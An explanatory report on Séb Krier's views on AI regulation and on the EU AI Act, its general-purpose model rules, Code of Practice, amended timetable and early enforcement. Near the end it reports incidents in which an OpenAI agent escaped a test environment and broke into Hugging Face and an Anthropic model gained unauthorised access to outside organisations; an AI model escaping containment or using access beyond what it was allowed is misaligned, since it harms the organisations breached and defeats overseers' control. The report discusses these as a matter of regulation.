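# Séb Krier on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

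## Who Séb Krier is and what the EU AI Act requires

Séb Krier is a lawyer by training who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and previously wrote policy for the British government. The EU AI Act, which binds Google DeepMind, is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds separate rules for the large models that many products run on. Krier's public work tends to favour bargaining between the people affected by AI over blunt general rules, so the Act is a natural test of his views.

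### Krier's career

Krier studied law at King's College London and public administration at University College London, then practised at two international law firms, Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. According to *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, a profile by the AI safety research training programme MATS, he began working on AI policy in 2018 at the UK Government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. He became the office's head of regulation and led what the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier* describes as the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector. He also represented Britain in international forums, including the European Commission. He later worked as a senior technology policy researcher at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center before joining DeepMind.

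His title there varies with the source. MATS lists him as a policy development and strategy manager, while the Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* gives "Frontier Policy Development Lead". The podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, introduced him as the company's policy lead for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people do). Fradkin also reminded listeners that Krier was giving personal opinions and not speaking for DeepMind, and Krier agreed. His views and Google's policy therefore can't be inferred from each other.

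### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 to regulate how AI is used. The Council and the Parliament, which legislate together, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as Gemini or Claude, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The finished Act therefore regulates AI systems according to their purpose and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

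The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, are lawful under heavy conditions. A third group carries only transparency duties. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is largely unregulated. The category depends on the use rather than the technology, so the same language model can draft an advertisement with no special duties but become part of a high-risk system inside a recruiter's software.

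A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, under product safety law, applies when the AI is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot, and that product needs an outside assessment. The second applies when the system's use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

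### Who owes what

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls providers "developers" and deployers "users".

Suppose a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on top of Gemini and sells it to a supermarket chain. Google is the provider of the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the supermarket is a deployer. The rejected applicant, whom the rules are meant to protect, has no duties. If the supermarket rebrands the tool as its own or modifies it substantially, it takes on the provider's duties too. This applies wherever the companies are headquartered, since the Act covers any provider that sells into the EU.

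Before it can sell the tool, the software firm has a good deal to do:

- run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, identifying foreseeable harms and reducing them;
- check that its training and test data are relevant and representative, and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation, and build the system so that it keeps logs;
- give deployers instructions that they can follow, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it;
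- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The firm also needs a quality-management system, a set of written procedures for staying compliant. It then carries out a conformity assessment, the formal check that the AI system meets the requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, the firm does this check itself, while for AI inside regulated products, the assessment follows the product's existing procedure. The firm signs a declaration, applies the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the AI system. After the sale, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

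The supermarket has fewer duties. It must use the tool as instructed, have competent staff oversee it, keep the logs, and tell workers and applicants that it is using such a system.

### The two tiers for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires every GPAI provider to document how it built and tested its model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model falls into the upper tier.

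That upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk once the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Training compute is an appealing proxy for risk because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

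Article 55 also requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and intrusion.

### The Code of Practice

The statutory duties are short and general. "Assess and mitigate" does not specify how often, by what method or to what standard. The three-chapter Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

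The transparency chapter is mainly a standard form on which a provider records facts about its model. The copyright chapter is more demanding. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories agree to use web crawlers that respect rightsholders' machine-readable opt-outs, install safeguards against models reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. They also agree to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have identified as large-scale infringers.

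The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. They commit to a written framework for managing systemic risk and apply it to each such model before release. The chapter singles out four risks for assessment: loss of human control over the model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

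Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that declines must still meet every duty in the Act. Signing gives a company an easier way to prove that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Non-signatories must show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time. It may also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the easier way to prove compliance with the duties that chapter covers. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

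Signing the Code protects a company less than a legal safe harbour would. In EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has formally recognised, gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) points out in an October 2026 update, and the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on GPAI models. Signatories still benefit from a favoured route to compliance and a better-informed regulator.

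### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages up to August 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the "digital omnibus", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for the Annex III uses were due to start. As of December 2026 the dates are these:

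| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties for new models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
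| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The GPAI rules therefore already apply. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of them, can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules, which account for most of the paperwork described above, do not apply yet.

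Missing standards were a major cause of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, due by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality-management systems, came out only in October 2026. Without standards, a provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and risks a fine if an authority later disagrees. Many member states were also late in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess. Legislators concede in the preamble to the omnibus that these delays, rather than the duties themselves, produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

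Besides moving dates, the omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts. Every provider and deployer previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The omnibus also gave small and medium-sized firms a simpler form of quality management.

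The change in supervision probably matters more for large technology companies. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that run on a GPAI model from the same corporate group. The Commission also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Google builds products on its own models and runs the largest search engine in Europe, so it will deal mostly with Brussels on these questions and much less with the national authorities of 27 countries.

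### Google's position

Google signed the Code, announcing its decision in a post titled *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews on 30 July 2025, attributes the post to Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google among the signatories that accepted all three chapters, alongside Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had said it would not sign, and was the only large American technology company to have refused at that point.

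In the post, Walker wrote that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but that the Act and the Code still "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. He also wrote that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year, or 8%, to Europe's economy by 2034 if Europeans adopt it widely. The post does not estimate what the Act costs.

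All of this is the view of Krier's employer, which has a direct commercial interest in how the Commission interprets the rules. The statement appeared under Walker's name and is not evidence of Krier's own opinion of the Act or the Code.

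## What Krier has said about regulation in Europe, the UK and the US

No direct statement by Krier on the EU AI Act, its rules for general-purpose models or the Code of Practice has surfaced. His closest remark, in his 2026 podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, was about how quickly European governments adopt technology, not whether the EU's rules are good. He said Estonia had automated much of its government very well, but its neighbours had little incentive to copy it straight away, and he expected the same change to take "quite a long time" in Brussels.

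Krier has a general theory of why regulation is so often crude and what could replace much of it. He set it out in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity and defended on the podcast. The Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, published it in September 2025. Its examples are traffic schemes, planning disputes and sugar taxes. It never mentions the Act, so any application to EU law is an inference.

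### Why societies end up with blunt rules

The argument begins with externalities, the costs that one person's activity imposes on someone else, such as diesel fumes coming through a bedroom window. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are normal in an economy with imperfect information and incomplete markets. Krier accepts this result and thinks it became the intellectual foundation of modern regulation, because it implies that markets fail nearly everywhere, which seems to give the state a reason to intervene just as widely.

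Krier objects, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the state doesn't know enough to do this well. The relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, who often couldn't put them into words. An official drafting a ban on diesel vans can't know which streets have children with asthma or which deliveries are urgent, and so writes one rule for all of them. Krier adds that such rules stifle innovation and that special interests learn to exploit them.

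Ronald Coase, the economist after whom Krier named his essay, argued that if bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and a neighbour could agree on a payment that left both better off than either a ban or unrestricted pollution would. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar arrangements in communities that govern shared fisheries and forests through their own local rules.

Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, the costs of finding everyone affected, getting them to agree on terms, and enforcing the agreement. With one factory and 10,000 residents, these costs can easily exceed the deal's value, so people turn to the government for a rule. The blunt rule is a reasonable second best while these costs stay high. Krier's case against it depends on them becoming low, so it isn't a reason to repeal a rule before that happens.

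### Agents that bargain

Krier expects AI agents, programs that can act on a person's behalf, to bring down the cost of negotiating. Each person would have an agent that follows their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and deals with millions of other agents in the background. A negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

Krier gave his clearest example to Benzell and Fradkin on the podcast. A typical rule forbids loud parties after 11 p.m., whoever the neighbours are and however much the party matters. Krier would keep the 11 p.m. cutoff but use it to decide who has to pay. The host would have the right to make noise until 11, so a neighbour who wanted quiet before then would have to pay for it. After 11, the neighbour would have the right to quiet, and the host would have to pay to keep making noise.

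Suppose the host values continuing the party after 11 at £200, and the neighbour values a quiet night at £50. Under an ordinary curfew, the party stops. Under Krier's version, the host might pay the neighbour £100 to continue, leaving the host £100 better off and the neighbour £50 better off. If the neighbour has a newborn and values quiet at £300, the host can't offer enough and the music stops. That neighbour could also buy silence before 11 for between £200 and £300. The party continues only if the host values it more than the neighbour values quiet, and whether it is before or after 11 determines who has to pay.

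The essay extends the idea to whole streets. When Krier lived in London, residents of his neighbourhood got cars banned at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shopkeepers. With agents, a taxi could pay a varying fee to cut through, while an ambulance would pass for free. A delivery lorry would be charged more to enter a street where a child has asthma, and its agent would either pay the residents or take another route.

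If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can hold out for a fortune. Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single offer. An owner who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through, because everyone receives the same price. He also suggests taxing people on the values they claim, so that someone who prices a house at $10 million to block a building owes tax on $10 million. Even this bargaining system needs some coercive rules, because the tax has to be compulsory although the club can be voluntary.

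In Krier's summary, governance would move "from statute to thermostat". Prices for noise, kerb space or electricity would adjust as people's circumstances changed, without a wait of years for a council to vote.

### What he leaves to the state

Krier would keep the state but have it stop planning outcomes and become what he calls a "framework guarantor". It would define property rights, run the courts that enforce the agents' contracts, and maintain criminal law and constitutional rights. For example, if a haulage company's agent agrees to a clean-air fee and the company refuses to pay, a judge has to be able to make the company pay.

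He also excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining. Someone who plans to release a pathogen would not accept a payment to stop, and no sum could compensate the victims. Krier calls protection against such people the state's first job, and says the state must set absolute limits on what agents may do. He rejects both a government monopoly over the AI laboratories and the libertarian view that society could do without a state.

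Within those limits he describes layers of control nested like Russian dolls, with the law as the outermost. Each company sets the terms of its own service within the law, and each user shapes an agent to their preferences within those terms. He thinks existing law already criminalises most of what a malicious person could do with an agent, such as fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers. But he accepts that some laws need updating, because it may be hard to prove criminal intent when software carried out the act, or to determine who along the "value chain" is responsible.

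The Act deals with that last problem by dividing duties between providers and deployers. Krier doesn't make this connection or say in the essay whether he thinks the EU divided them well. His framework is plainly compatible with some of what the Act and the Code contain. For example, a duty to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon concerns the kind of risk that he says nobody can bargain over. His framework conflicts more with the high-risk rules, which impose the same general duties on every CV-sorting tool. Both points are inferences from his general position.

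Krier takes a similar view in his work on AI safety. He co-authored a December 2025 paper on "distributional AGI safety", which concerns the dangers that arise when many agents interact. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces part of the abstract in *Séb Krier, continued* (2025). The paper proposes closed or partly closed "sandbox" economies in which agents trade under market rules, with audits, reputation systems and oversight.

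On the podcast he said he worried more about people misusing AI than about AI systems developing harmful aims of their own. He wouldn't rely on training a "pure-hearted" model to prevent either. He expects societies to restrain AI agents much as they restrain people, with laws, norms and penalties.

### The conditions he attaches

Krier is more tentative in conversation than in print. He told Benzell and Fradkin that cheap negotiation at scale was "a big assumption", that he hadn't really thought about timelines, and that he mostly meant the essay to offer a hopeful picture. He could see agents managing people's calendars well within a couple of years. The noise market would take longer, because a local council would have to adopt it, residents would have to use it, and people who benefit from the current arrangement would resist.

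A harder problem is deciding who holds the right at the start. Two neighbours can't bargain over noise until someone has decided whether the default is noise or quiet, and that decision makes one of them richer and can change the result. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even though the deal may not be efficient. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier proposes starting from the rights that centuries of law have produced and letting democratic politics revise them, though he describes democratic institutions as slow and captured.

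The question of defaults quickly turned political on the podcast. Benzell asked who should have to pay when an office neighbour never showers. Krier, who described his bias as classical liberal, gave the right to the man who smells, arguing that he wasn't harming anyone. Both hosts immediately objected that he was. Agents could have negotiated a price between the neighbours, but not settled whether the smell was a harm.

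Krier also discussed inequality, citing an experiment in which Anthropic let some employees' agents trade personal belongings. As he recalled it, people with more capable models got better deals, and those with weaker models didn't notice what they had missed. He expects the advantage to shrink as models improve, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he would give poorer people vouchers for agents. But the experiment is a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledged, because the essay relies on users quickly abandoning agents that serve them badly, and people who can't see that they got a poor deal have no reason to switch.

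No outside court can hold a sovereign government to its promises, a point Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and calls a tricky challenge. He hopes that public records of the deals, along with automated audits of government, would discourage governments from breaking their word.

Krier also doesn't want bargaining everywhere. When Benzell described a video game in which citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm computes the best policy, Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable. He said that being a good neighbour and taking part in civic life are worth keeping as they are, and that he expects the real outcome to be "a big messy thing".

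### A more competent state

Krier's views on state capacity are harder to document because several come second-hand from *Séb Krier — a persona analysis* (2026), an unsigned and apparently machine-written profile that quotes his posts and interviews. Its quotations deserve less weight than the essay or the podcast.

In a post on X on 21 March 2026, Krier wrote that with drastically better public institutions "we could probably also tolerate riskier and more innovative policymaking". He added that anyone who cares about risk from AGI should prioritize a competent state. His reasoning is probably that a government can permit more in advance if it notices and corrects failing policies early, because its mistakes then do less harm.

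That reasoning could support two opposing arguments about the EU's AI Act, neither of which Krier has made. Delays in producing technical standards and setting up supervisory bodies would suggest that Europe should fix its administration before it adds more rules. But a state that is slow to notice harm also has a stronger reason to require precautions before a product goes on sale.

His practical suggestions concern government paperwork. In April 2026, according to the same profile, he posted a list of 14 processes that AI agents could already improve, including pre-filled tax returns, building permits and eligibility checks for benefits. When someone replied that AI might just make bureaucracy more bearable and so help it grow, he said this worried him too and that governments needed stronger incentives to slim down.

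The profile also cites two interviews from 2024. In August he told James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that governments could simplify and speed up many regulatory processes, mentioning nuclear, wind and solar power. In November he spoke to Daniel Faggella for the first episode of a series on AGI governance. Faggella asks his guests to rate the importance of AGI governance from one to ten and to say what regulators should do now, according to the show notes, The Trajectory's *Sébastien Krier*. The profile gives Krier's rating as 5.5.

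Krier wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* with two co-authors, so its views are joint ones (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly matched in power. Krier and his co-authors argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it for surveillance and control on a previously impossible scale, or private groups could gain so much from it that the government lost its authority. They recommend human oversight inside automated agencies, technology that protects privacy, and regulation that can adapt. Krier therefore doesn't see state capacity as simply good, since a state can become capable enough to threaten the people it serves.

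### Deployment and models

Krier also thinks AI's effects depend more on how people use it than on what the underlying models can do. The profile quotes a December 2025 post on Marginal Revolution in which he says that most of the value and change will come "from products, not models".

Bullock and colleagues explain why a gap opens between the two. Companies have to fit AI into old systems and retrain staff, regulation can delay adoption, and the public may be slow to trust the technology in medicine or finance. In one of their examples, a tax department tested a system for detecting fraudulent firms. The system correctly flagged firms that didn't exist, as inspectors confirmed, but the department had no clear process for acting on the flags and followed up slowly and inconsistently, which a better model would not have fixed.

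On the podcast, Krier applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own development. He expects AI to do much of the work of building better models, but he treats that as separate from change in the wider economy, which still has to wait for adoption, manufacturing and integration. Even so, he said he expected faster economic growth within ten years and AI to spread more quickly than electricity had.

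The Act regulates both uses and models. If the effects of AI depend on how it is deployed, rules for particular uses, such as recruitment software, seem better aimed than rules for models. But the use-based rules are also the ones that most resemble the one-size-fits-all regulation Krier criticises in the essay. His two ideas therefore support different conclusions about these rules, and he hasn't said publicly how he would reconcile them.

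The joint paper also bears on the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, because it cites research suggesting that training compute can understate what a finished product can do. The research, by Davidson and others, covers improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they often cost less than 1% of the original training. With one such improvement, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, above it, though its actual total would barely change. The paper discusses this research in the context of forecasting capabilities, not writing laws, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

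### Britain and the United States

Krier has helped to write rules for AI in Britain. Besides leading the public-sector review, he designed policies on new problems such as the oversight of automated decision-making, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That work doesn't show what he thinks of Britain's approach compared with the EU's.

On the podcast, Fradkin asked Krier to compare AI in London with AI in New York, where Krier now lives. (The transcript labels the reply "Seth", for Seth Benzell, but the question and the answer make clear that Krier is speaking.) He said London felt more academic and more "governance-oriented", which he put down to the universities at Oxford, Cambridge and London, the UK AI Safety Institute, and a government that took up AI early. He said New York had a more varied crowd, with more people from the edges of culture. He was describing two professional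 scenes, and he didn't say that Britain regulates AI better or more heavily than America does.

He has been just as reserved about American law. He told Benzell and Fradkin that his policy team has to respond to outside events, and gave two examples without offering an opinion on either: California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models (the transcript has "CA 53"), and the debate over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws.

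Krier's sharpest comparisons between countries are about competence. He contrasted Estonia with Brussels and remarked that parts of the German and British governments still use fax machines. Estonia and Germany are both in the EU and apply the same AI Act, so that law can't explain the difference he sees between them.

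## Where Krier's arguments and the Act's defenders part

Krier objects to blunt rules where something better could replace them. The EU AI Act should be judged by the same standard, since a rule can be costly and crude but still better than the alternatives available today.

### What compliance costs

Krier thinks that a single rule for everyone imposes needless costs on many people. This implies that the Act costs too much to follow, but he hasn't said so. Companies do make that complaint, and Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked some of them for details in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups, then ran a workshop for 15 people. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it.

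The researchers picked participants for variety rather than at random, so the study shows what kinds of burden firms face but not how many firms face them. The high-risk rules didn't yet apply, so interviewees mostly described preparations and fears.

Most of them supported the Act's aims. The software company SAP said it would rather comply with one European law than 27 national ones. A common complaint was that the Act duplicated existing rules. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with risk-management rules it already follows as a German bank. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, would happily register an AI system but didn't want to keep "20 or 50" documents about it up to date.

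Smaller firms lack the legal departments that handle this work at large ones. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half working through the Act with a developer who happened to be interested in regulation. Some companies avoided high-risk products altogether. The head of research at Empion, which works in recruitment, said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" because good engineers document their work anyway, but called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. These statements are consistent if the difficulty of complying depends mainly on how a firm already works and how many people it can spare.

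The usual starting point for estimating compliance costs in euros is the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000, and expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. But it made this forecast for an earlier draft of the law, before any company had tried to comply, and didn't include the cost of the delay and legal uncertainty that the interviewees complained about.

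The Act's defenders reply that most AI products face few duties or none. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. He also points out that providers only have to reduce risks as far as they reasonably can. He doubts that cutting paperwork would help much, because he thinks most of the burden will come from the Act's substantive requirements.

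Some of the burden also comes from missing standards and authorities. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that they didn't know who would audit them, and that firms ignoring the Act were gaining an advantage over firms trying to follow it. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, replied that industry had helped cause the delays it was now citing as a reason to reopen the law. Krier warns in general terms that special interests learn to exploit rules, and if Bering is right, they can also exploit efforts to simplify them.

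### Fixed lines and adaptable rules

In his essay, Krier criticises rules that treat unlike cases alike. This implies an objection to the Act's fixed categories, but he hasn't raised it himself. Systemic risk is the easiest category to test because its threshold is a number, 10^25 operations of training compute.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and then by 6. The 6 approximates the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to improve the model.

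Take two invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| | Parameters | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 400 billion | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Small model | 70 billion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The large model is 3.6 times over the line, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The small one reaches 63% of the line, so the presumption doesn't apply. Training the small model on 24 trillion tokens would have put it over the line with no added parameters, and training the large one on 4 trillion would have kept it under. The threshold therefore measures the size of the training run, not the size of the model or the harm it could do.

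The threshold worked well at first as a filter for the most advanced models. In July 2025 it covered every frontier model, according to Henry Papadatos's commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). It is weaker on models that learn from other models. A small model trained on a large model's answers can pick up some of the large model's skill without repeating its training run, and Meyers notes that many models now learn from each other this way. The calculation also leaves out improvements made after training that take little compute, and it doesn't measure how many people use a model or what tools they connect it to.

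The Commission can correct for this by designating individual models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of registered users, or by changing the threshold itself, which doesn't require legislators to amend the Act. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation with an alert approved by a simple majority, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

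These powers answer the criticism that the Act is too rigid, but they create uncertainty for investors. Meyers worries that investors will fund a product believing it falls outside the strict rules, and that the Commission will then change what those rules cover. He wants the Commission to use such powers cautiously for now. A rule that adjusted as often as Krier's "thermostat" would make planning even harder, unless the people it governed could predict the adjustments.

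Krier accepts some fixed lines. His 11 p.m. noise cutoff determines which neighbour has to pay, much as the compute threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case about a model's risk. But a provider can't pay to be released from its duties, even by buying the consent of the people at risk.

Critics have a stronger case against the high-risk categories. Meyers calls them crude because the Act treats all AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education as high-risk, whether it marks a weekly spelling test or a final exam. Several companies in the Bertelsmann study said nobody can judge a system's risk without knowing where a customer will use it.

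Defenders can point out that the duties within a category are flexible. Providers have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", so the spelling test may justify much lighter checks than the exam. But a civil society group told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's filters for low-risk cases already looked like a loophole. Making a rule depend more on context also makes it depend more on companies describing their own context honestly, or on regulators having time to check.

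### Harms that nobody can bargain over

Krier is closest to the Act's defenders on rules for the most capable models. He argues that the state should prevent catastrophic risks rather than leave them to bargaining, though he hasn't said whether the Act or its Code of Practice does this well.

A company can't bargain with the victims of a future pandemic, because nobody knows who they will be. Liability is a more serious alternative, under which companies can build what they like but must pay for the damage they cause. It works when the victim can identify the culprit, prove the cause and collect the money.

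Compensation is hard to collect when the harm is very large. Suppose a company worth €10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, so society would gain by spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than its €10 billion, so its own expected loss is €100 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the sum an insurer could pay. Liability also has less legislative support in the EU than it might have had, because the Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive. Meyers regrets this because the directive could have clarified who was responsible for what.

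That leaves rules that apply before harm occurs. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during drafting, makes the best case for its safety chapter. He argues that it goes well beyond what companies were doing voluntarily in 2025. For example, Anthropic's safety policy didn't address manipulation at the time and Meta's didn't address loss of control, but signatories have to cover both. They also have to describe the steps that could lead to a harm and estimate its likelihood and severity.

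Signatories must decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too risky, so that they don't face the question for the first time when a launch is due. They must also bring in independent evaluators, publish summaries of their findings and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. Papadatos also sees limits, because each company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, whereas American aviation regulators require everyone to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours.

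Critics say the Code adds duties that legislators never passed. According to Meyers, the Act expected model providers and national regulators to do most of the drafting, but the Commission gave civil society groups a large say. He reports that industry found the drafts' demands unrealistic, while others feared that such detailed rules would turn safety into box-ticking. Meyers was writing before the final text came out, but Meta objected to that version too, claiming that it restricts innovation, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

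The Code's requirement for independent evaluators illustrates the critics' point, because Article 55 of the Act requires providers to test their models but doesn't say that outsiders must take part. Defenders can answer that signing the Code is voluntary, though this is only partly convincing, since companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission. Still, somebody has to decide what "assess and mitigate" means in practice, and without the Code each company would have to guess what the Commission would accept.

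### The Commission's first questions

The Commission's AI Office began using its enforcement powers soon after it got them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had received requests by 1 September and that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright.

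The safety questions became urgent over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, confirmed that both companies and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

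The Commission asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, they apply to the OpenAI incident, because Hugging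 Face has customers in Europe.

Papadatos had warned a year earlier that the Code doesn't cover models a company uses only internally. The incidents strengthen the case for rules on dangerous models, but they also expose this gap in Europe's existing rules. If the Commission's reading doesn't hold, a company could be required to run detailed safety checks on a model it sells but not on a more dangerous one it is still testing.

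By early December the Commission had found no breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

Ordinary law can also cover incidents like these, because the victims are known and solvent companies caused the harm. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A lawsuit can't help with the cases the safety chapter was written for, in which the first serious failure might also be the worst.

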